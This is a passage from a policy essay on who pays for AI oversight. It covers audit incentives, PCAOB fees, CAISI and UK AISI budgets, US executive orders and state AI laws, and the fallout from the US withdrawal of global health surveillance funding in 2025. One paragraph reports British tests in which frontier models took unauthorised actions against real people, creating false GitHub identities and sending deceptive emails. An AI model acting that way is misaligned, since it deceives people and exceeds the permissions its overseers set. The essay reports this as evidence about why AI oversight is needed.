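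Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to file such a false reading. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The improvement was incomplete, because suspiciously many particulate readings still fell just below the limit.

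About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than at the comparison plants. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator punishing extreme violations far more often than small ones. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases just over it.

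By the trial's own tentative estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. J-PAL, the research network that publicises the trial, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the regulator issued new guidelines in 2015 requiring random assignment.

### The money or the power to choose

In most markets, whoever pays for an assessment also chooses the assessor, so it is hard to tell whether paying or choosing does the damage. The Gujarat trial does not settle this because the plants lost both roles at once. The researchers had raised the money for the central pool, and the four changes were introduced together.

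The details still suggest that bias comes from the payer's power to choose and dismiss the rater. After 1974 S&P was charging issuers, but its ratings rose only for those with more to offer or more to gain. If being paid by issuers were enough to cause bias, ratings should have risen for all of them. Mählmann's result also fits, because an agency in a long relationship has more future business to lose. Investors have also influenced raters when the investors were the clients.

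Duflo and colleagues make a similar argument about their own reform. They think that paying auditors from a central pool without assigning them at random would have left plants free to shop for a lenient one, and that re-checks alone would also have been weak, because a reputation for leniency would still have attracted customers. The size of the fee did matter, because the old fee was too small to pay for honest work.

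Random assignment probably solves less of the problem for AI than it did for pollution. Gujarat's auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants against legal limits, so nobody could choose what they measured. AI evaluation has no settled list of things to test, and the drug trials suggest that a sponsor can get favourable results even from well-run studies. A developer that had to accept a random evaluator could still steer the evaluation if it wrote the instructions. Random assignment is also awkward when an evaluator needs months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for auditors in that position.

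A payer could fund scrutiny of itself with much less harm if someone else decided what to examine, who should examine it, what to publish and whether to rehire the evaluator.

### A compulsory fee

The United States has funded its regulator of company auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in roughly this way since Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The board sets standards for the audits of public companies, inspects the firms that carry them out and punishes misconduct. Most of its money comes from the companies those firms audit.

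Under the US Code (2021), a company's share of the fee is its average stock-market value over the previous year, divided by the combined value of all the companies that pay. According to PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*, the fee generally applies to companies worth more than $75 million, with separate thresholds for investment funds and brokers, and failure to pay breaks the law. With narrow exceptions, an auditor also may not sign a clean opinion on the accounts of a company whose fee is overdue, according to PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

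Large companies pay most of the total. Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit* reported that in the fee's early days the board was notifying more than 8,500 companies, of which the top 1,000 were to pay 87 per cent of the money and just under two-thirds would pay $1,000 or less. This fits Olson's pattern of large members paying for small ones, but here the law sets the amount, so a company that dislikes an inspection cannot reduce its contribution or send the money to a more lenient regulator.

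The same rule would help in the example. If a levy raised $10 million for B in proportion to budgets, the large organisation would pay $5.3 million and each small one about $0.5 million. B would reach the level that the nine want, and A would fall only to $18.9 million. The large organisation would have good reason to oppose the levy, because it would pay more than half the cost of its own scrutiny. Fees to an industry body would not provide the same protection if its members controlled it, as they might control SAFA.

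The PCAOB's independence from its payers has limits. Companies fund the board through a fee without choosing it, but they still choose and pay the auditors it oversees. The board also depends on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, which appoints its members. The SEC must also approve the board's budget and fee each year, according to its *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that the new chair is a retired auditor from EY, one of the large accounting firms, and that the board has been replaced after changes of administration before.

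The SEC can therefore shrink the regulator even though no single company can. The fee fell from $375.9 million in 2025 to $306 million in 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*, and the board planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817. In a statement that Mondo Visione republished, an SEC official said that the fee "functions as a tax" on companies and warned of excessive burdens. In August, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the board would close its Office of the Investor Advocate. According to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, the board has approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needs the SEC's consent. Companies that want less scrutiny can still lobby the officials who make these decisions, but they have to do so through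 a political process in which other people can take part.

### When biased oversight is better than none

A payer that funds only the oversight it likes may still leave everyone better off. In the example, each small organisation would give up about $3 million of its own spending to avoid losing the large one, even though the large one buys no B. Similarly, a hospital benefits from tests for weapons knowledge whatever the developer's reasons for paying for them.

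Some defend issuer-pays on similar grounds. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, compared it with investor-paid and government-sponsored ratings and concluded that it gives markets a stronger and less biased signal. It found that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, higher-rated ones defaulted less often over ten years. Issuer-pays also eases the free-rider problem, because a company with a good rating wants everyone to see it, whereas an investor who has bought a rating has a reason to keep it from rivals.

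A biased judge can rank bonds correctly and still rate all of them too highly. This does little harm to an investor who is choosing between two bonds and knows that ratings run high. It matters much more when a decision depends on a fixed threshold, as it would if a developer could release any model that an evaluator judged safe enough.

The Gujarat audits show how little a pass can then be worth. The engineers found 41 per cent of plants under the old system within the particulate limit, but the auditors had passed 93 per cent. Even if the auditors passed every plant that was within the limit, a pass raised the chance that a plant was within it from 41 per cent to only 44 per cent (41 divided by 93). The regulator knew that the audits were unreliable and hardly looked at them, so they probably misled few people, but plants went on paying for them. A public that trusted such reports about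 AI would be worse off. A critical finding from an evaluator that the developer chose deserves more weight than a favourable one, because the evaluator had less reason to make it.

Biased oversight can also do harm by discouraging something better. Suppose the nine would have agreed to buy $9 million of A and $9 million of B, the best they could do on their own, but decide they don't need an agreement because of the large organisation's spending. They are still slightly better off with the large organisation, because it supplies so much A. But they would be worse off if its presence also reduced B from $1.2 million to below about $0.75 million, for example because it hired the testers who would otherwise have worked on B.

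## What governments pay for and what they leave to others

A national government is the obvious candidate for the large organisation in the example. It runs or protects hospitals, power grids and armies that an AI failure could damage, and it can raise money by law. On Olson's condition, it should often be willing to pay for testing even if nobody else contributes. A programme costing $84 million a year, for instance, would cover its cost if it cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss by 0.84 percentage points. Governments do pay for testing, but not much, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, pays much less than Britain.

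### Budgets

CAISI received $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) puts its working budget closer to $15 million, because a government technology fund also lent it $10 million over two years. IFP estimates that a technical specialist costs the centre about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $10 million would pay for fewer than thirty specialists and nothing else. In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration renamed the centre CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most of its published work carries the older name.

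*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which would then be roughly $80 million.

The companies that these bodies examine spend far more than they do. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That implies costs of nearly $21 billion. At that rate, the company spends CAISI's yearly appropriation in about an hour. CAISI does not need to spend as much on testing a model as a company spends on building it, so the ratio is a poor measure of how well the centre can do its job, but it helps explain why the centre has trouble hiring. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that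 the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

The European Commission's AI Office regulates AI as well as testing it. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), the Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but some of them promote AI research and adoption rather than work on oversight.

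Any country can use what these bodies publish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes British tests from July 2026 in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. British taxpayers paid for the finding, which is just as useful to a software company in Brazil. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea also belong to an international network of testing bodies, which publishes shared guidance on how to measure AI systems. Governments without testers depend on what these institutes and the developers choose to release.

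A country's size evidently does not determine how much of this cost it pays. Olson and Zeckhauser's work on NATO suggests that the United States would pay most of it. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. The Associated Press figure suggests closer to $350 million, since American federal spending is roughly four times British public spending, but even that is more than twenty times what CAISI has.

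### Why a large stake does not become a large budget

The officials and legislators who set a state's budget bear little of the loss if things go wrong, and they get little credit for paying to prevent an accident that then does not happen. So oversight may easily be worth its full cost to the state, which is Olson's test, without being worth it to the person who signs the budget.

Broad support for CAISI has not secured as much money as its supporters want. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to put the centre into law, in a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient". He proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure. The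 committee's chairman also wanted more money but did not want to endanger the bill. The senior Democrat would have voted for the increase, Kratsios has said that more resources would help, and OpenAI has asked for them.

An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund.

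| Yearly budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation for 2026 | $10 million |
| House bill, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal CAISI | $26 million |
| The president's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| UK AISI, from the Associated Press comparison | about $80 million |
| IFP's estimate for a CAISI that does all its assigned work | $84 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |

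The Institute for Progress (IFP) is campaigning for a larger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but IFP's figure of $84 million may be too low. IFP assumes that a test, once built, can run for many years before it needs a major update, but the SuperGLUE benchmark became too easy for leading models much sooner.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 turned out to be much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own, but this serious warning affected the budget less than one might expect. By IFP's account, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. Officials responded with meetings and a new executive order, which they could arrange faster than an appropriation.

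Rivalry with other states also discourages spending on oversight, because a government that delays its own companies' models may fear that another country's will overtake them. But rivalry encourages governments to fund tests of foreign models. The president's request for 2027 includes $16 million of new funding, partly for evaluating Chinese models and comparing progress in different countries.

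Companies also lobby both for and against government testing. A developer may resist a test that could delay its product but still want the government to run a respected laboratory, because a good result there would reassure customers at public expense. In 2026, companies took opposite sides.

### American policy in 2026

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May. The draft asked developers to show certain models to the government up to 90 days before release, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Trump cancelled it hours before the ceremony, saying that he did not want to threaten America's lead over China (The Decoder, *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*). Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor David Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the order, and that OpenAI had supported it. Musk and Meta both denied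 this, saying that Musk and Zuckerberg had each spoken to Trump only after he abandoned the order (Gulf News, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*). Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) conclude in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a few last-minute calls could stop even an order with no mandatory force.

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June that cut the 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR, whose *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls the change "a minor win for the tech industry" and describes the rest as much the same as before. Under the order, agencies use a secret benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, makes the final decision. Developers may then give the government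 early access, and the two sides jointly choose the "trusted partners" who get access next.

The detailed framework followed in August. White House staff discussed it with selected companies but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models, meaning those that outsiders cannot download, and only if they are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk. It defines neither condition clearly. During the review, the developer has to keep detailed logs of who uses the model and limit its own employees' access. That could give the government some insight into how companies use unreleased models internally, which many earlier proposals did not cover. However, officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release, when changing plans is hardest.

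The framework excludes open models, including the Chinese systems that worry US officials most. The government can download and test those without permission, so the exclusion matters less for testing than for the businesses involved. Some makers of open models told Nolan that customers might prefer rivals whose products seemed to have official approval.

The White House's AI framework is oversight that the state buys mainly for itself. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that researchers and allied governments can only guess how the process works. Economists call this kind of good, which members can share but outsiders cannot, a club good. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), one official defended the arrangement by saying that the government need not broadcast everything that is unclassified. Some secrecy is reasonable,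 because developers could train models on published test questions and attackers could exploit published weaknesses.

Outsiders still receive some of the benefit. The June order also set up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find software flaws and distribute repairs. It directed officials to offer defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A hospital can install a repair without seeing any test results, but it learns nothing about whether the model gives safe medical advice.

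The White House also considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and officials drafted an order to create one. The plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, publicly objected, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards before the government did more, and the three companies went on to plan SAFA. A White House official quoted in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) said the leading companies "need to come to a consensus on what they want".

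Waiting for agreement benefits any company that wants no rule, because it can block one just by continuing to disagree. Even if the three companies agree, their decision won't bind a fourth.

On 29 September the administration announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Trump spoke of "tremendous self-regulation" and named the Justice Department and the FBI to deal with wrongdoing (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). By early November the administration had not said how it would check that the companies were keeping to the accord.

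### Making developers pay

A government unwilling to pay for AI oversight can require companies to pay for it. This option appeals to American states, which have large populations to protect but no AI testing institutes.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of any covered developer's annual revenue.

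Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Others may follow. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits.

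The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require developers to admit outside evaluators into the development process. OpenAI supports the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor, wants to move oversight away from the intelligence agencies. She told readers of Nolan's newsletter in August that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

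| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Compulsory outside scrutiny | Who chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No annual audit | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | No annual audit | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | The developer, unless the state assigns auditors |
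| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Evaluators inside the company | Depends on the final text |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Evaluation when the Commission decides on one | The Commission |

When the law requires an audit, the company usually hires the auditor, as it did in Gujarat before the trial. Illinois has time before 2028 to improve on this by assigning auditors or having someone else repeat part of their work. Whoever finishes the FRONTIER Act faces the same choice. An evaluator who works inside the company can see a great deal, but better access may not produce franker reports if the company can replace that evaluator.

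Compulsory audits also need a government that acts on them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wants agreed measurements, a way to report failed checks and a duty to fix the problems testers find. These all require officials who understand the results, so the second route saves a government less money than it first appears to.

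Federal politicians could also close this route. Obernolte and Trahan have drafted a broader framework that would put CAISI into law and override many state AI laws, although it includes its own provisions on frontier safety. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. If Congress overrides the state laws and leaves CAISI with $20 million a year, the country could lose the spending those laws require of companies and gain little public money to replace it. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced, which could give the state laws more time.

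### What governments prefer to examine

Governments tend to pay for oversight of dangers to the state. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tells the centre's staff to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They must also look for hidden backdoors in rival countries' systems. The June order is narrower still, because its benchmark covers only cyber abilities. The British government made a similar choice in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

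These priorities are easy to defend, because a biological weapon made with a model's help could kill a great many people, and governments alone hold much of the secret knowledge needed to test for that risk. But CAISI's mandate does not mention jobs, privacy or the concentration of power. Other agencies do collect employment figures and enforce privacy laws, so the government as a whole covers more than CAISI does. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would add some monitoring of AI's effects on workers. Still, nobody in the American government is responsible for assessing these effects together.

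CAISI's mandate gives it another reason to be gentle with American companies. It is the industry's main point of contact in government, and it must also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Its recent published assessments of single models cover Chinese systems, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of Z.ai's GLM, so readers of its website learn more about the weaknesses of foreign models than about those of the models most Americans use. CAISI also tests leading American models under voluntary arrangements, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Part of the reason for the imbalance in what it publishes is probably legal. Anyone can test a model whose weights are public and report the results, while an American company may share a closed model only on condition of secrecy.

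The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether. That seems too strong, since NIST lists guidance issued under the centre's new name, including a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's performance, which is open for comment until February 2027. But advice on how to test doesn't provide test results, and members of Congress began asking in August why the reports on particular systems had stopped.

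A state has even less reason to examine its own use of AI. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June 2026 presidential memorandum directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with the companies that make it. The agencies that judge the most dangerous models are therefore also under orders to use AI more. CAISI has an agreement to help evaluate AI that federal departments buy, but such evaluations can show whether a product works and is secure, not whether officials use it to watch people unlawfully or refuse them benefits. Kulveit and colleagues worry about governments that no longer need their citizens. Assessing that risk would require figures on how many official decisions AI makes, which a government gains little by publishing.

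### The power to compel

Defenders of state oversight can accept all this and reply that only a government can force a company to open its records, fine it for lying, forbid a release or tax everyone who benefits. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary steps were good but rested "only" on their goodwill. Voters can also remove a government that neglects oversight, which they cannot do to a company or a donor.

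Governments can supply this kind of good when they choose to, as they do for road safety. The American traffic safety agency crash-tests the cars that Americans buy, publishes the results and sets standards that every manufacturer has to meet, so drivers do not need to trust the manufacturer's own account.

An electoral mandate is worth less when voters cannot see what officials do with it. The August framework was secret, so two critics who agree on little else had to judge it without being able to check the document. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies could not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears overregulation, called it a licensing system in all but name.

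Politicians may also interfere with the findings. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that officials will soften unwelcome results to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. A government can reduce the risk of interference by compelling access and collecting fees itself, while leaving the testing and the decision to publish to people whom neither ministers nor developers can easily dismiss.

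CAISI is far from that position. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre has had three names since the Biden administration created it in 2023. Obernolte's bill would make the centre harder for a president to abolish, but Congress would still set its budget each year.

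## What happened when the United States stopped paying for global health surveillance

The US government paid for much of the world's disease surveillance for decades, then ended most of that support within a few months in 2025. What happened next is useful evidence of what other payers might do if Congress stopped funding CAISI, since AI oversight has little precedent of its own beyond the collapse of the donor FTX in 2022. Like AI oversight, disease surveillance relies on tests, trained staff and records to find dangers early, and its warnings help people who did not pay for them.

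### Theories of the leading power

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. Stabilising it meant keeping a market open for goods that others could not sell, lending abroad in bad times and rescuing banks in a panic. Hegemonic stability theory, which grew out of this argument, treats the world as one of Olson's privileged groups, with states as its members. It implies that a shared good will shrink when the leading state stops paying for it.

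Robert Keohane objected in *After Hegemony* (1984) that cooperation can outlast the power that set it up. International institutions let members see who is keeping their promises and spare them from negotiating every issue from scratch, and maintaining an institution is easier than founding a new one. Duncan Snidal argued in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that when a leader declines, the next few countries have more reason to contribute, and a handful of them may be able to strike a bargain. Snidal also noted that a state strong enough to pay for everyone is often strong enough to make others pay, so smaller countries do not always benefit without contributing.

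If Kindleberger was right, the loss of American money should have left a lasting gap in disease surveillance. Snidal's argument suggests that several other states might have filled the gap, and Keohane's suggests that the existing institutions would at least have survived.

### What the United States paid for

The United States gave the most surveillance funding to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency that collects reports of outbreaks and coordinates the response. WHO's members owe dues based on their income and population, and many also contribute voluntarily. American dues were 22 per cent of the total, the highest rate the rules allow, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026). From 2017 to 2024, these dues came to between $109 million and $122 million a year, while American voluntary payments ranged from $105 million in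 2020 to $694 million in 2022. In 2022 and 2023 the United States supplied 15.6 per cent of WHO's revenue, more than any other donor.

Other programmes depended far more heavily on the United States. Since 1984 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had funded the Demographic and Health Surveys, in which interviewers ask a representative sample of households about births, deaths and illness. PRB's *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025) counts more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries. Many poor countries do not register every death, so the surveys are often the best evidence of how many children die. They supplied 57 per cent of the UN's data on deaths of under-fives in the least developed countries, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). Jerving's *Demographic and Health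 Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (2026) puts the last American contract, with ICF, at $236.8 million for 2024 to 2029, or roughly $47 million a year.

USAID also paid for the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET). Its analysts combine crop reports, market data and satellite images, and they often predict major food crises up to nine months ahead, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). Aid groups use the forecasts to move supplies before a famine starts.

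The Global Measles and Rubella Laboratory Network was much cheaper. Bloomberg's *The US Is Withdrawing From Global Health at a Dangerous Time* (2025) reported that its roughly 700 laboratories tested about 500,000 samples a year for $8 million, or $16 a sample. The laboratories also tested for dengue, yellow fever and Ebola. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had funded the network since it began 25 years earlier.

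American spending on outbreak detection is harder to add up. One USAID programme, STRIDES, was worth about $245 million, according to *The cost of blind spots* (Mirugwe, 2026). USAID staff across the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) gathered news of disease, and CDC staff helped to transport and analyse samples (NPR, 2026).

### How the funding ended

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed an executive order to withdraw the United States from WHO and stop funding it. The government sent formal notice two days later and announced on 22 January 2026 that the withdrawal was complete. WHO has questioned whether the United States can leave without paying the dues it owes. According to Think Global Health, members' unpaid dues had reached $184 million by WHO's assembly in May 2026. The United States accounted for three-quarters of the amount unpaid for 2025, but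 46 other countries also failed to pay that year's dues on time.

The other programmes ended faster. The government froze foreign aid in January 2025 pending a review, and FEWS NET went offline. The government ended the survey programme on 24 February, and by March it had decided to stop funding the measles laboratories. It cancelled about 83 per cent of USAID's programmes and had effectively dismantled the agency by the middle of the year.

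### Effects on budgets, surveys and laboratories

Reports of WHO's budget cut differ because they use different starting points. Members approved about $4.2 billion for WHO's core work in 2026 and 2027, 21 per cent less than it had planned. The cut from the previous two years was about 14 per cent before adjusting for inflation, according to Devex's *What you need to know about WHO’s 2026-2027 budget proposal*. The whole budget, including emergencies and polio eradication, fell by 9 per cent.

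WHO's staff fell further, to 8,569 people at the end of 2025, nearly 10 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Health Policy Watch put the total reduction at nearly a quarter by mid-2026. Support for WHO's contingency fund for emergencies dropped by more than 30 per cent in 2025. In September 2026 WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, denied that it was in crisis and ruled out a new wave of cuts, according to РИА Новости's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026).

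The end of the survey contract halted more than two dozen surveys and closed off much of the data already collected. King's *Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) Data Again Available to New Users* explains that new researchers could no longer apply for access and current users could not add countries to their existing access.

*Measles Vaccination, Disease Surveillance and Labs Hit Hardest by US Budget Cuts* (Health Policy Watch) reported WHO's warning that the measles laboratories faced "imminent shutdown", but the network stayed open. *Global Measles Vaccine Coverage Remains Fragile* (Samantaroy, 2026) reports that measles killed an estimated 72,000 people in 2025, a historic low. The United States, Mexico and Bolivia have since lost their official measles elimination status, but only because the disease spread among unvaccinated people. Weaker testing might take years to affect the number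 of deaths, and it would also make estimates of deaths less reliable.

### The late detection of Ebola in 2026

Critics of the cuts point above all to an Ebola outbreak in the eastern DRC. When officials announced it on 15 May 2026, there were already 246 suspected cases and 65 suspected deaths. Think Global Health (2026) found that no earlier Ebola outbreak had been so large when it became public. Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Notes from the Field*, call it the second-largest Ebola outbreak in history. By 2 December, the outbreak had caused 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

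Some surveillance in the area had stopped. The IRC, an aid group that lost American funding and so has a stake in the argument, had cut its work from five areas to two in Ituri province, which became the centre of the outbreak (IRC 2026). The State Department told NPR that it was false to claim the changes at USAID had hurt the American response.

Other factors would have delayed detection under any budget. The standard field tests in the DRC do not reliably detect Bundibugyo, the rare Ebola species that caused the outbreak. According to Michigan Public's *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak* (2026), samples had to travel more than 600 miles to a laboratory in Kinshasa, and armed conflict made the region hard to work in.

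Mirugwe concludes that the delay was far outside the usual range for outbreaks in Africa between 2017 and 2019, which took a median of 8 days to detect. Whether it was depends on when the outbreak began. The first known suspected patient fell ill on 24 April, 21 days before the announcement, and a quarter of the earlier outbreaks took 28 days or more to detect. If the first case was around 1 April, as the CDC estimated, the delay was about 44 days, longer than for at least three-quarters of the earlier outbreaks.

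Mirugwe calls the link to the cuts circumstantial because nobody has published data on which surveillance work near the outbreak stopped. The cuts probably removed some people who would have reported the outbreak sooner, but nobody yet knows how many days of delay this caused.

### Who stepped in

Other payers have replaced between about a seventh and a third of the money in the three cases where a rough comparison is possible.

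| Programme | American money lost per year | Replacement per year | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, from higher dues | About $600 million | $90 million | 15 per cent |
| WHO, if China also pays its whole pledge | About $600 million | $190 million | 32 per cent |
| Demographic and Health Surveys | About $47 million | About $14 million | 30 per cent |
| Measles laboratories | $8 million | $2 million | 25 per cent |

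In May 2025, WHO's members agreed to raise their dues by a fifth, which would bring in $90 million a year, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. The same week, China pledged $500 million over five years. Caixin Global (2025) reported this pledge alongside the $600 million shortfall that the American withdrawal had left in WHO's 2025 budget.

Seventeen months later, there was still no record that China had paid any of the $500 million it had pledged, according to a Taiwanese report based on foreign coverage (林, 2026, *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*). China now pays the most in dues, but Liu reported in *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* that its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025. If the pledge turns out to include China's higher dues, the 32 per cent in the table is too high.

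WHO's reduced budget was still nearly $1 billion short in May 2026, down from $1.7 billion a year earlier. Indonesia's health minister, Budi Gunadi Sadikin, who is a candidate to lead WHO, argued in November that the agency should rethink its spending instead of seeking replacement money, according to CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO* (2026).

Foundations did more for the smaller programmes. In July 2025, five months after the survey contract ended, the Gates Foundation committed $39 million over three years, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. By May 2026, fifteen surveys were under way. International agencies and the countries surveyed also pay for individual surveys, as some did before 2025, so the table covers only part of the spending. The Gates grant runs out in 2028, and the foundation has had little success attracting other donors.

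The measles laboratories received $2 million in 2025 through an emergency appeal, half of it from one foundation, according to the WHO Foundation's *Disease Detection*. The money helped them keep testing without interruption. The WHO Foundation describes a major reduction in American support, so some of that support may have continued. If it did, donors replaced more than a quarter of what the network lost. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, estimated that the network needed $9 million and concluded that philanthropy could not fill the gap.

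The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) declared a continental emergency over Ebola and drew up a joint response plan with WHO. Within days, Britain, Germany, the Gates Foundation and the United States itself promised help, but Africa CDC said pledges then fell from $500 million to $290 million in a week. Donors seem to fund the response to a visible emergency more readily than the surveillance that might have caught it earlier.

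### How the predictions fared

In the invented example, the nine small organisations supplied only 12 per cent of the previous total after the large one left. The surveys and the measles laboratories fit this pattern fairly well. The United States had been the main or only payer, and others replaced roughly a quarter to a third of its money. Most of the replacement money came from foundations, which theories about leading states leave out.

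WHO fits the model badly. The United States supplied only about a sixth of its revenue, and the model predicts that the other contributors would replace nearly all of that. If six organisations in the example had $100 million each, each would give $4 million. If one left, the other five would give enough extra to replace 95 per cent of its contribution. WHO's remaining contributors replaced far less than that share.

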